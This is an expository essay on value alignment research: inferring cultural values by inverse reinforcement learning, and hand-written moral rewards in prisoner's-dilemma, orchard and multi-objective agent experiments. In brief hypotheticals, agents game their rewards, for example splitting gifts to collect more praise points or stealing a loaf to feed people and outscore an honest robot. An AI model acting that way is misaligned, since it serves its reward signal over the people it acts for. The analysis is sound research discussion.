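The second test replaced onions with money. One agent starts with five units and the other with two, and each has to spend one or two units at every step. Every six to ten steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other gets two. At each step, the first agent chooses whether to donate one unit. Its reward has two learned parts, plus a one-point penalty whenever its balance reaches zero.

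| Source of the reward | Other agent has the resource | I have the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking only | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sharing only | 1 | 1 |

The agent with the Latino reward donated more often than the one with the White reward. Both tended to donate when they had more money and the other agent had run out. The result held when the researchers changed the length of the game and the probabilities of the expenses.

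The researchers matched onions to money by hand, and they acknowledge that features made this way can introduce bias. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They then carried over the learned values, added the penalty for running out, and trained new agents on the result. The learned values were just two numbers for each group. One number in each pair was 1, so the groups differed only in the other number, which was 0.08 for one group and 0.27 for the other.

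The result follows almost automatically from those numbers. Suppose a donation keeps the other agent supplied for one more step but risks leaving the giver with nothing for one step. A giver with nothing loses two points, one from the lost reward and one from the penalty. Donating is then worthwhile if the risk is below 0.27/2, or 13.5%, for the agent with the Latino reward, and below 0.08/2, or 4%, for the other. The agent with the Latino reward therefore tolerates more risk and donates more often. Both agents would have behaved the same way if 0.27 and 0.08 had come from a survey.

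The sizes of the two values, 0.27 and 0.08, also depend on the choice of features. One of the original 18 numbers records whether the chef is holding an onion, which seems a closer match for "I have the resource" than an onion already in the pot. Using it would have changed the standard of comparison. The values also differ more than the groups' behaviour did, since 0.27 is more than three times 0.08, while Latino participants shared less than twice as much as White participants.

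The program learned how much weight to give to sharing, but the researchers told it what would count as sharing in the new game, so most of the transfer came from them. Recognizing that passing an onion and donating a coin are similar acts takes the shared sense of similarity that McDowell thought people rely on when they apply words like "kind".

Nobody has yet checked whether the two groups of people would differ in the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this test and say that if people behaved differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned. They mention a study by Lee Cronk in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local gift-giving custom. Cronk's result, like those of the games in small-scale societies, suggests that people's generosity in one setting may not predict how generous they are in another.

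### What people want and how well they pursue it

Even if the agents had matched people in every game, the learned reward might differ from what the people wanted. For example, a player who passes 16% of their onions and cooks the rest could be doing so for several reasons.

| Explanation | What the player wants | How the player acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Own soup, by a margin of 1.65 | Usually picks the option they prefer |
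| Haste | To help every time | Follows a cooking routine and stops to think about only 16% of onions |
| Failure to notice | To help whenever asked | Notices only enough calls to pass 16% of onions |
| Perversity | To help, by a margin of 1.65 | Usually picks the option they like less |

An assistant trying to give this player what they want should leave the other chef alone if the first explanation is right, and pass more onions if any of the other explanations is right. Oliveira and colleagues' method assumes something like the first.

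Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and inattention. Together these produce the person's policy π:

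p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and does what the person does. So no behaviour can rule out any reward function, just as knowing that two numbers add up to ten doesn't rule out any value for the first.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor). Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that preferring shorter programs doesn't help. In an empty explanation, the person wants nothing and the planner always produces the behaviour we observe. A few extra lines can turn any program for a planner and reward that together produce this behaviour into a program for the empty explanation, so the empty explanation is never much longer than the shortest real one. The perverse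 explanation only reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner make the total small instead of large. It is therefore about as short as the sensible explanation, but an assistant that adopted it would work against everything the person wanted.

They also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is considerably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which of a person's habits are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. Purchase records alone don't show that this is a bias while paying more for better chocolate is not.

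This part of the argument is weaker. If people do act from wants and plans, the true explanation of their behaviour might be long and still be the shortest way to generate it. A preference for simple theories has helped physicists find the laws of physics, even though those laws are complicated. But the perverse explanation would still be about as short as the true one, so simplicity would give hardly any reason to choose between them.

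Researchers can often resolve the milder kind of ambiguity, such as whether two rewards are 0 and 1.65 or 10 and 11.65, or make it harmless. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the observer already knows how the person chooses. Mindermann and Armstrong's result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

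Giving the player five minutes instead of one would not show whether haste or selfishness explained the earlier choices. A generous player who had been rushed would now share every onion, but so would a selfish player who is willing to help only when there is plenty of time. To conclude that the player was hasty, the observer must add a sensible assumption that the game doesn't provide, which is that extra time improves people's choices without changing what they want.

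### Assumptions and the structure of values

Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough. One candidate is that people who regret an action probably acted against what they wanted.

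Adding assumptions has its own risks. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each situation and infer the rest from it. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly but still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that even a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future can, in the worst case, produce an inferred reward that has almost nothing in common with the true one. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of human irrationality reduced the errors, so better assumptions can help.

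Researchers can investigate attention directly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people's attention follows the same pattern in every demonstration. The robot asks for more demonstrations in which the person concentrates on features they seem to have neglected, and it treats these as better evidence about those features. In the cooking game, the researchers could ask players to watch the bridge and then play again. If the players shared more, that would suggest they had missed the calls before, unless they took the request as a hint to share.

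Different formulas can predict the same gift in a dictator game with a fixed sum, but varying the payoffs can separate some of the motives. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between two randomly drawn pairs of payoffs. If the chooser gets three units either way and the other person gets three or five, an altruist picks five and someone who hates being behind picks three. Stanley and colleagues estimate that most people give some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. Their estimate depends on assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than not, which rules out in advance the perverse explanation that people tend to choose what they don't want. They deliberately leave out intentions, reputation and social norms.

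Another reply starts from how a person's values depend on each other. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A program using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she really just wants to avoid the flu. A program that could represent the connection between the two could infer some of her values from others and predict how she would feel about outcomes she has never faced. De Font-Reaulx is similarly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having seen the cousin near one.

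The same confusion could arise in the cooking game. The learned reward gives points for an onion on the bridge, although a helpful player presumably cares about the other chef's soup. An agent that pursued this reward hard enough might leave onions on the bridge for a chef who had gone home. A program that modeled why the onion mattered would avoid this mistake, but to infer the reason it has to assume that the player's beliefs and reasoning are roughly sound, so this approach needs normative assumptions too. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who wants to smoke only because they wrongly think it harmless.

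Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each named value its own reward and then learn how much weight each agent puts on it. This could show that two people agree on what counts as helping but differ in how much they care about it, which a single learned reward cannot show. The researchers have tested the method on simulated firefighters and simulated drivers choosing routes. Someone still has to name the values beforehand. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about integrity. To find out whether a person has it, an interviewer must know to ask about cases such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, which already takes some understanding of integrity.

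### Whether average behaviour is a group's value

Even if these methods could recover exactly what motivated each player, averaging the results might not give the values of a culture. With an average of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.28, the Latino group probably included many people who shared little or nothing and a few who shared a lot. An agent that plays the average may resemble very few of them. If the researchers had sorted the same 300 people by gender, they would probably have found a larger difference than they found between the cultural groups, but few people would call the results the values of men and the values of women.

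People also fall short of their own ideals. Suppose 80% of the players had said afterwards that a chef with an easy kitchen ought to help one with a hard kitchen, although they had passed only 16% of their onions. An agent trained on their play would copy how little they helped without learning the ideal. Oliveira and colleagues didn't ask players whether they ought to help, and they list the lack of data on beliefs and intentions among the study's limitations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the wider assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

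Behaviour is arguably better evidence of what people value than the ideals they profess. A man who has praised generosity for forty years and never given anything away probably doesn't value it much. But a single failure is much weaker evidence. Mindermann and Armstrong make this complaint about economists who infer preferences from choices, since people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail. People's behaviour also includes how they respond to their failures, when they apologise, make amends, and praise those who did better. A program that tracks only onions misses all of this, and training on people's stated judgements would capture some of it.

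Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, says in a University of Washington announcement of the study that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". Children learn a great deal by watching their parents. But they also hear their parents regret losing their tempers, and parents who don't share still tell their children to. Some children grow up to be more generous than anyone they watched.

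Oliveira and colleagues recognise that an agent that learns from a group may pick up the group's prejudices. They suggest monitoring what the agent learns and does, and blocking behaviour that is discriminatory or that breaks the society's laws or principles. This is a reasonable precaution, but in the worrying cases the group's average behaviour is itself discriminatory, so the designer has to decide what to block by appealing to what the group's members would endorse, to the law, or to the designer's own view of what is right. A designer who is willing to correct a group's prejudice also needs a reason not to correct its stinginess.

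## Kindness rewards given to agents in social dilemmas

A designer who doesn't want an agent to copy a group's stinginess can write a moral reward by hand and see what the agent learns from it. Researchers have often tried this in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all do. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi wrote rewards based on several moral theories and let agents with different rewards learn by playing each other.

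### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating earns a player one point less than defecting and gives the other player two points more. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 2.

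Tennant and colleagues had each pair of agents play 10,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. An agent's state is the pair of moves from the previous round. The agents choose at random at first and gradually rely more on what they have learned. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff from the game. The other agents receive payoffs in the same way, but they learn only from a moral reward, in which x is the agent's own payoff and y is the other player's.

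| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | x + y |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality-seeking | 1 − (gap between x and y) / (x + y) |
| Kind | 5 for cooperating, 0 for defecting |

Three of these rewards depend only on the current round:

| Agent's move, other's move | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Equality-seeking | Kind |
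|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A fifth moral agent, the mixed one, gives equal weight to equality and kindness. By the end of training, the pairs had settled into these patterns:

| Pair | What they do | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | Both defect | 2 and 2 |
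| Selfish and equality-seeking | Both defect | 2 and 2 |
| Selfish and any other moral agent | Only the selfish agent defects | 4 and 1 |
| Any two utilitarian, norm-following, kind or mixed agents | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| Equality-seeking and any of those four | Both cooperate, except that the equality-seeking agent defects in 15–20% of runs | About 3.2 and 2.7 on average |
| Equality-seeking and equality-seeking | Both defect in half the runs | 2 and 2 in those runs |

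Oddly, the norm-following agent cooperated in every run with a selfish agent that always defects. The norm is to cooperate with those who cooperate, and after the other player has defected, the agent's reward is 0 whether it cooperates or not. Presumably the program's way of breaking ties determined its choice.

### Kindness to a constant defector

The selfish agent learns to defect every time, so the kind agent ends up earning 1 point a round from the game while its partner earns 4. The kind agent's own reward is still 5 points a round, which gives a return of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 at the discount factor of 0.9 that Tennant and colleagues used. This is the highest return it could get with any partner.

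This is arguably generous. The defector gets 4 points instead of the 2 it would get from another defector, and the pair's total rises from 4 to 5. The kind agent's cooperation doesn't depend on getting anything back, which fits Miller's view that a generous person is generous even towards enemies. The utilitarian agent behaves the same way, though its reward, unlike the kind agent's, includes the other player's payoff.

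But Miller also requires the giver to part with something they value. The kind agent's reward doesn't include its own payoff, so the point it gives up each round is no loss to it. Its reward doesn't include the other player's payoff either. If the designers changed the game so that cooperating took one point from the agent and two from the other player, the utilitarian agent would stop, because each move would lower the total by three. The kind agent would keep cooperating and collect its 5 points. It habitually chooses the move called "cooperate", which helps people only because of how the designers set up the game.

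Even in the original game, the habit does less good than a conditional one could. Suppose a Tit for Tat player replaced the kind agent, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. A partner that always defected would get 4 once and 2 from then on, a return of 4 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 22. A partner that always cooperated would get 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A selfish agent that worked this out would cooperate, and both players would earn 3 per round, whereas the kind agent gives its partner no such reason to cooperate.

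The mixed agent was meant to combine virtues, but it behaved almost exactly like the kind one because its formula rewards cooperating more than defecting, even against a constant defector. Cooperating scores 0.7, from half of 0.4 for equality and half of 1 for kindness, while defecting scores only 0.5. By this arithmetic, equality needs more than 62.5% of the weight before defecting scores higher and the agent stops being exploited. Tennant and colleagues found in their experiments that only very high weights on equality made the agent more defensive.

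### Equality between poor players

Against a constant defector, the equality-seeking agent scores 0.4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects and avoids being exploited. But equally low payoffs score as well as equally high ones, as with Zhang and colleagues' fairness bonus, so two such agents that are both defecting have no reason to stop.

The problem is worse in the volunteer's dilemma, another game in the same experiments. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1, the lowest payoff in the game, if both defect. Pairs of equality-seeking agents still defected together in 40% of runs, more often than an equality-seeking agent paired with a selfish one. This is the problem in Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to say that something improves when the better-off lose what they have and nobody gains. Fehr and Schmidt's formula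 ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection because it also counts the player's own payoff.

The equality reward also produced less equality than the other moral rewards did. This was partly because the equality-seeking agent learned slowly; it stopped exploiting cooperative partners when Tennant and colleagues trained it for longer. But longer training can't make the agent prefer 3 each to 2 each, because the reward is the same for both.

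### Moral rewards for language models

The same team has since given rewards of this kind to language models. Its survey, *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (2023), argues for combining explicit moral principles with learning. Tennant and colleagues, like McDowell, doubt that fixed rules can cover every situation, but warn that a model that infers its values entirely from human behaviour or feedback may learn the wrong ones without anybody noticing. A written moral reward at least lets people read what the agent is learning from. The survey does not settle whose values should be written down.

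In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and colleagues trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by three. They used utilitarian and norm-following rewards and tested the trained models on four other games. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop paper from the same project, reports that some moral strategies carried over to several of the new games.

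A model could pass such a test by learning a principle, or by learning to prefer whichever word had meant "cooperate" in training. To tell these apart, Tennant and colleagues swapped the words for the two moves. A model guided by a principle should then choose the word that now meant "cooperate". The results weakened the case that the models had learned a moral principle, and suggest that they had learned something close to the kind agent's habit.

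*MoralReason* (2025) raises a related objection, that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model generalises. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) partly answers it. A language model trained on moral rewards in purely numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive settings with unrelated content. This happened only when the training used repeated public-goods games, in which several players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, and when the game's complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not carry over, possibly because a model can get by in a two-move game by favouring one word, whereas contributing sensibly to a shared pot takes more attention to what other players do.

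Agents can also learn the wrong lessons from games. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took language-model agents through a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents then earned 27.4% less in a public-goods game with punishment. In a different game with four players, letting agents send each other a single word raised cooperation from zero to 48.3%.

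*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples instead of with a reward. The researchers calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one, then trained the model to imitate one or the other. Their moral player is *homo moralis*, an idea from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. This player gives some weight, κ, to what would happen if the other player acted in the same way. In the simple prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating with a defector scores (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × 3, and defecting scores 2, so the player cooperates when κ is above one half. This third route to the kind agent's behaviour includes neither a bonus for cooperating nor any concern for the other player's payoff.

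Language models without special training have been inconsistent in these games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put several of them in dilemmas about issues such as privacy and green production, and none behaved morally throughout. All of them cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public-goods game. Part of the reason may be that players can contribute a little in a public-goods game but have to choose between full cooperation and none in the prisoner's dilemma.

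### Guilt and envy among five agents

Moral rewards had already worked in more complex settings than a table of four payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties to the rewards of agents that moved around a simple video game in groups of five. They describe the penalty for being ahead as a crude model of guilt and the one for being behind as a crude model of envy.

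In the game Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if one of them leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. An agent does best by picking apples while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents in both games can fine one another.

Two agents rarely pick apples at the same instant, so comparing their rewards at each moment would be useless. Hughes and colleagues gave every agent a running total in which old apples gradually fade:

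new total = γλ × old total + apples just collected

Here λ is a constant that, together with the discount rate γ, sets how fast an apple's contribution to an agent's total shrinks. Guilt and envy depend on the differences between the agents' totals.

Ordinary selfish agents failed in both games. In Cleanup, guilt worked well if enough agents had it, but envy did not increase cooperation. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Envy helped a great deal, even when only one agent in five was envious, because envious agents fined those who overpicked. Hughes and colleagues think timing explains much of this. An agent that strips a patch suffers from the shortage only much later, when it is hard to learn what caused it, but guilt and fines come almost immediately.

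The envious agents preserved the orchard even though their reward was not generous, so a group's success is poor evidence that its members have a generous reward. The weights on envy and guilt also came from a search for what worked. The best results came from a weight of 5 on envy and 0.05 on guilt. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed a much higher guilt weight of 0.6 for many people.

These agents needed to see everyone's running total, and Tennant and colleagues note that selfish agents could exploit them. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies whether agents can cooperate without observing each other's rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) considers dilemmas in which the agents' positions differ, so equal rewards may not be fair.

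### Helping as the cost rises

Mao and colleagues test an agent's reasons for helping by making it less rewarding to help and checking whether the agent continues. They used Hughes's guilt penalty when they tried out this test. To illustrate the idea, they compare two people who volunteer for a charity. If one quits as soon as the date they wanted to impress leaves, and the other carries on alone, the second seems to have the better motive.

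The experiment has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. An act counts as helping if the short agent tries and fails to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks that fruit and puts it down, and the short agent eats it. The researchers made the tall agent give up more to help by placing a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit, since it cannot eat while it crosses.

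Three tall agents trained with deserts up to 15 cells wide and were tested with deserts up to 20. The agents received a penalty of β times the amount by which their running total exceeded the short agent's.

| Tall agent | β | Helping as the desert grew |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | Helped most throughout |
| B | 0.5 | Helped less than A |
| C | 0.25 | Stopped once the cost rose |

The order matches the strength of the penalty, so the test detected a difference that the researchers had built in. That is a useful check before anyone tries the test on an agent whose motives are unknown. The test also identifies agents that help only when helping is easy, since an agent like C might look perfectly helpful in a world without deserts.

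Mao and colleagues say they cannot yet conclude anything about these agents' moral cognition. An agent might keep crossing the desert only because it is slow to adapt to penalties of any kind. To rule this out, they would have to show that it gives up morally neutral tasks when the penalties for those rise, but they had not run that part of the test.

The guilt penalty creates another difficulty, because the tall agent can also reduce its lead by eating less. The running total keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next, so the agent pays for the same fruit again and again. If the short agent has eaten nothing, one fruit eventually costs the tall agent

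β × (1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + …) = 40β

without discounting. Even for agent C, that is ten times what the fruit was worth. An agent that stopped helping may therefore still have been avoiding inequality by going hungry, much as the equality-seeking agents settled for 2 points each. Counting acts of help would not reveal this.

Persistence is also a better measure of a motive's strength than of its kind. The patient agent with ten units of food would have given up as much as 5.13 points for its neighbours' repayments. If they repaid it ten times as generously, it would give up ten times as many points. Removing the neighbours would reveal the agent's motive, just as removing the date reveals the volunteer's.

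The kind agent from the prisoner's dilemma would score highest on a test that measured only how much an agent would give up to help. If cooperating lost an agent three points and still gave the other player only two, the utilitarian agent would stop, because the total would fall. The kind agent would continue however many points it lost, because its reward doesn't include them. Testing it on neutral tasks might not expose this either, because a designer could build an agent that avoids losing points everywhere else but always helps, whatever it loses.

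A better way to tell concern from habit is to vary how much the help benefits the short agent. An agent that cares about the short agent should stop fetching yellow fruit when the short agent has had enough, and should not fetch any when there is no short agent. Mao and colleagues expect that if they removed the short agent, their tall agents would probably not understand the difference or change what they did.

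## Moral requirements added to an agent's task reward

Tennant and colleagues' kind agent learned only from its moral reward, so it had no other task for kindness to interfere with. The designer of a delivery robot wants it to deliver parcels and also to behave decently on the way. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, combine both aims in one reward. The designer writes the moral requirements as a separate reward and adds it to the task reward, with a weight large enough that the best policy for the combined reward is always one of the morally best policies.

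### A weight for morality

The moral reward consists of penalties and praise. The agent gets −1 whenever it breaks a norm, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory. It gets up to 1 point for a praiseworthy act, depending on how praiseworthy the designer thinks the act is. Acts that are bad but permitted score 0. The combined reward is

reward = task reward + w × (penalties + praise)

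Suppose an agent can either help a hungry person or ignore them. Over the day, helping yields 6 task points and 2 moral points, while ignoring them yields 10 task points and no moral points.

| Policy | Task | Moral | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 2 | Total, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Ignore | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Helping scores 6 + 2w and the alternative scores 10, so the weight w must be greater than 2 for helping to come out ahead. If there are more policies, the designer compares the morally best one with each rival, divides the task points it gives up by the moral points it gains, and picks a weight above the largest result. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as the agent is able to behave ethically in it. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's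 result about strict priorities, because the weighted reward only has to put the right policy first, not rank all the others correctly.

In an experiment on civility, two agents travel to work across a small grid, and rubbish blocks the path of the one that is learning. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts the other agent if it lands there, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The learner gets 20 task points for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. Hitting the other agent scores −1 on the moral reward and using the bin scores 1. Three policies can come out best, depending on the weight:

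| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The moral returns are small because the discount factor of 0.7 reduces a point earned four steps later to 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The middle policy earns half of that, apparently because it uses the bin only when throwing the rubbish would hit somebody. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 7.1, and a standard learning program settled on always using the bin within 1,500 rounds. But at that weight, always using the bin is worth 2.294 and the middle policy 2.282, so a slightly worse learner could easily have ended up littering.

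The threshold of 7 depends on the scale of the task rewards, so it doesn't measure how much civility matters. If the designer multiplied all the task rewards by ten, the threshold would rise to 70, although litter would be no worse than before. An enormous weight isn't a safe choice either. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) trained groups of agents to gather resources in a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. The moral value was beneficence, which in this game meant making sure that the whole population survived. The agents learned it, but too large a weight could stop them from learning their own task. The team therefore trained agents to give the moral reward strict priority, then searched for a low weight that would make the same behaviour best under the combined reward.

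### Praise without obligation

Generosity belongs in the praise part of the reward. For Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, norms set the minimum that morality demands, while praise also covers supererogatory acts such as charity, which are good but not required. In J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958), a soldier throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. People admire him, but they don't think the other soldiers failed in their duty. His act doesn't fit a theory that sorts all acts into obligatory, forbidden and neutral, but a reward with a separate term for praise seems able to represent it.

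The problem arises when the agent maximises this reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define behaviour as ethical only if it breaks no norm and is as praiseworthy as possible. In the litter experiment, the middle policy breaks no norm but could be more praiseworthy, so the designer raises the weight until the agent abandons it. By the same definition, every soldier near the grenade who stayed put behaved unethically. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition looks too restrictive, but say they need it to prove their guarantees, and compare it to the assumption in game theory that rational players maximise their utility. That is a good reason to use the definition in a proof, but it doesn't show that the soldiers who stayed put did anything wrong.

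The example with weights didn't show how demanding this is, because the agent had only two options. Suppose instead that it can give away any number of its ten units of food, and that it loses one task point and earns half a moral point for each unit it gives. Giving four still yields 6 task points and 2 moral points, but if moral points have any weight above 2, the agent gives away all ten units, as it did when the other person's food counted for more than its own.

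A designer could stop the praise after four units, and the agent would then give exactly four. The designer would be deciding how much generosity is enough and making the agent supply it every time. The designer could instead give norms a large weight and praise a small one. With a weight of 1 on praise, the agent would do its duty, but it would be generous only when giving a unit reduced its task reward by less than half a point. This comes closer to treating generosity as optional, but the agent would never make the gifts that people admire most, which require a large sacrifice.

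Neither version represents an act that is better than the alternative but still optional. If giving has the higher total, a maximising agent must give, and if the totals are equal, nothing in the reward marks giving as better. Requiring heroism seems harmless to a robot that owns nothing and has no life of its own to sacrifice, but the robot's task points usually stand for somebody's interests. If a household robot gives away its owner's dinner every night, the owner bears the loss.

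Rewarding an agent for each praiseworthy act also invites reward hacking. If the designer awards one point per gift, whatever its size, an agent with four units to give earns four points by giving them one at a time but only one point by giving them all together.

Praise can outweigh the penalty for wrongdoing, because the formula adds the two together. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want a robot never to steal what it was sent to buy. Suppose theft scores −1 and feeding a hungry person scores 1. A robot that steals a loaf and feeds three people with it scores 2, while an honest robot with no bread to share scores 0. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that some policy can earn the most praise possible without breaking a norm, and here earning the most praise requires stealing.

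### Ranked values

Putting honesty strictly above feeding people would prevent the theft. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to any number of values in a fixed order. The agent compares policies as a dictionary orders words, by the most important value first and by the next one only if there is a tie. In one of their examples, an agent has four possible acts:

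| Act | First value | Second value | Third value | Total with weights 100, 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 |

Acts A and B tie on the first value, and A ranks higher on the second. The weights turn this ranking into a single reward. Weights of 4, 3 and 1 would also work, but the method searches for small weights because it assumes the designer must give something up to provide rewards.

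The agent's task becomes one of the values, called achievement, and the designer may never rank it first. In the main experiment, a car drives through a grid with two pedestrians and some bumpy areas, and it should put safety first, comfort second and achievement third. It earns 14 task points for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. It also loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area. A car that optimized only for achievement would earn 10 task points, with average penalties of 20 on one of the other two values and 7.5 on the other. The trained car earned 6 task points and incurred no penalties.

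This car behaved well, but its reward doesn't encode the ranking. Achievement has a weight of 1, and the other two values have weights of 0.75 and 0.55. Whichever weight applies to safety, the penalty is at most 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points for a collision and at least 2 × 0.55 × 10 = 11 points for two bumps. On a street where the car could avoid a pedestrian only by driving over two bumps, it would hit the pedestrian. The weights work on the original grid because the car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps there. The designer has to repeat the calculation for a new street, so the reward fails the test of transfer even though the method passes it.

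The calculation is slow to rerun. It took nearly five hours with seven values and about 820,000 states, and the time grows exponentially with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, report that the car behaves differently when the values are ordered differently, so whoever chooses the order is making a moral decision.

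### Comparing the scales

Choosing weights is harder when the scores come from rival moral theories. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman published a small example called "Cake or Death" in 2016. An agent doesn't know whether morality requires it to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. The agent can also ask a companion which is right before acting. If it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and a wrong choice earns nothing, it asks first, because asking is worth 2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for baking immediately and 1.5 for killing immediately.

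Abel, MacGlashan and Littman consider this the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik object that if the companion recommends killing, killing three people counts as the morally best act. They allow that the example may be a deliberate joke, but its numbers also raise a serious problem. Without a companion to ask, the agent would kill because the designer gave killing 3 points and baking 1.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, look for a way to act under several moral theories without letting the theory with the largest numbers decide. That can happen if the agent multiplies each theory's score by its confidence in that theory and adds the results. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. A utilitarian theory, which counts all harm, gives −5 to doing nothing and −1 to diverting. A theory that counts only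 harm the agent causes gives 0 to doing nothing and −1 to diverting. With equal confidence in both, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5, so the agent diverts. But the second theory could equally well give −10 to diverting, since any negative number ranks it below doing nothing. Diverting would then score −5.5, and the agent would do nothing.

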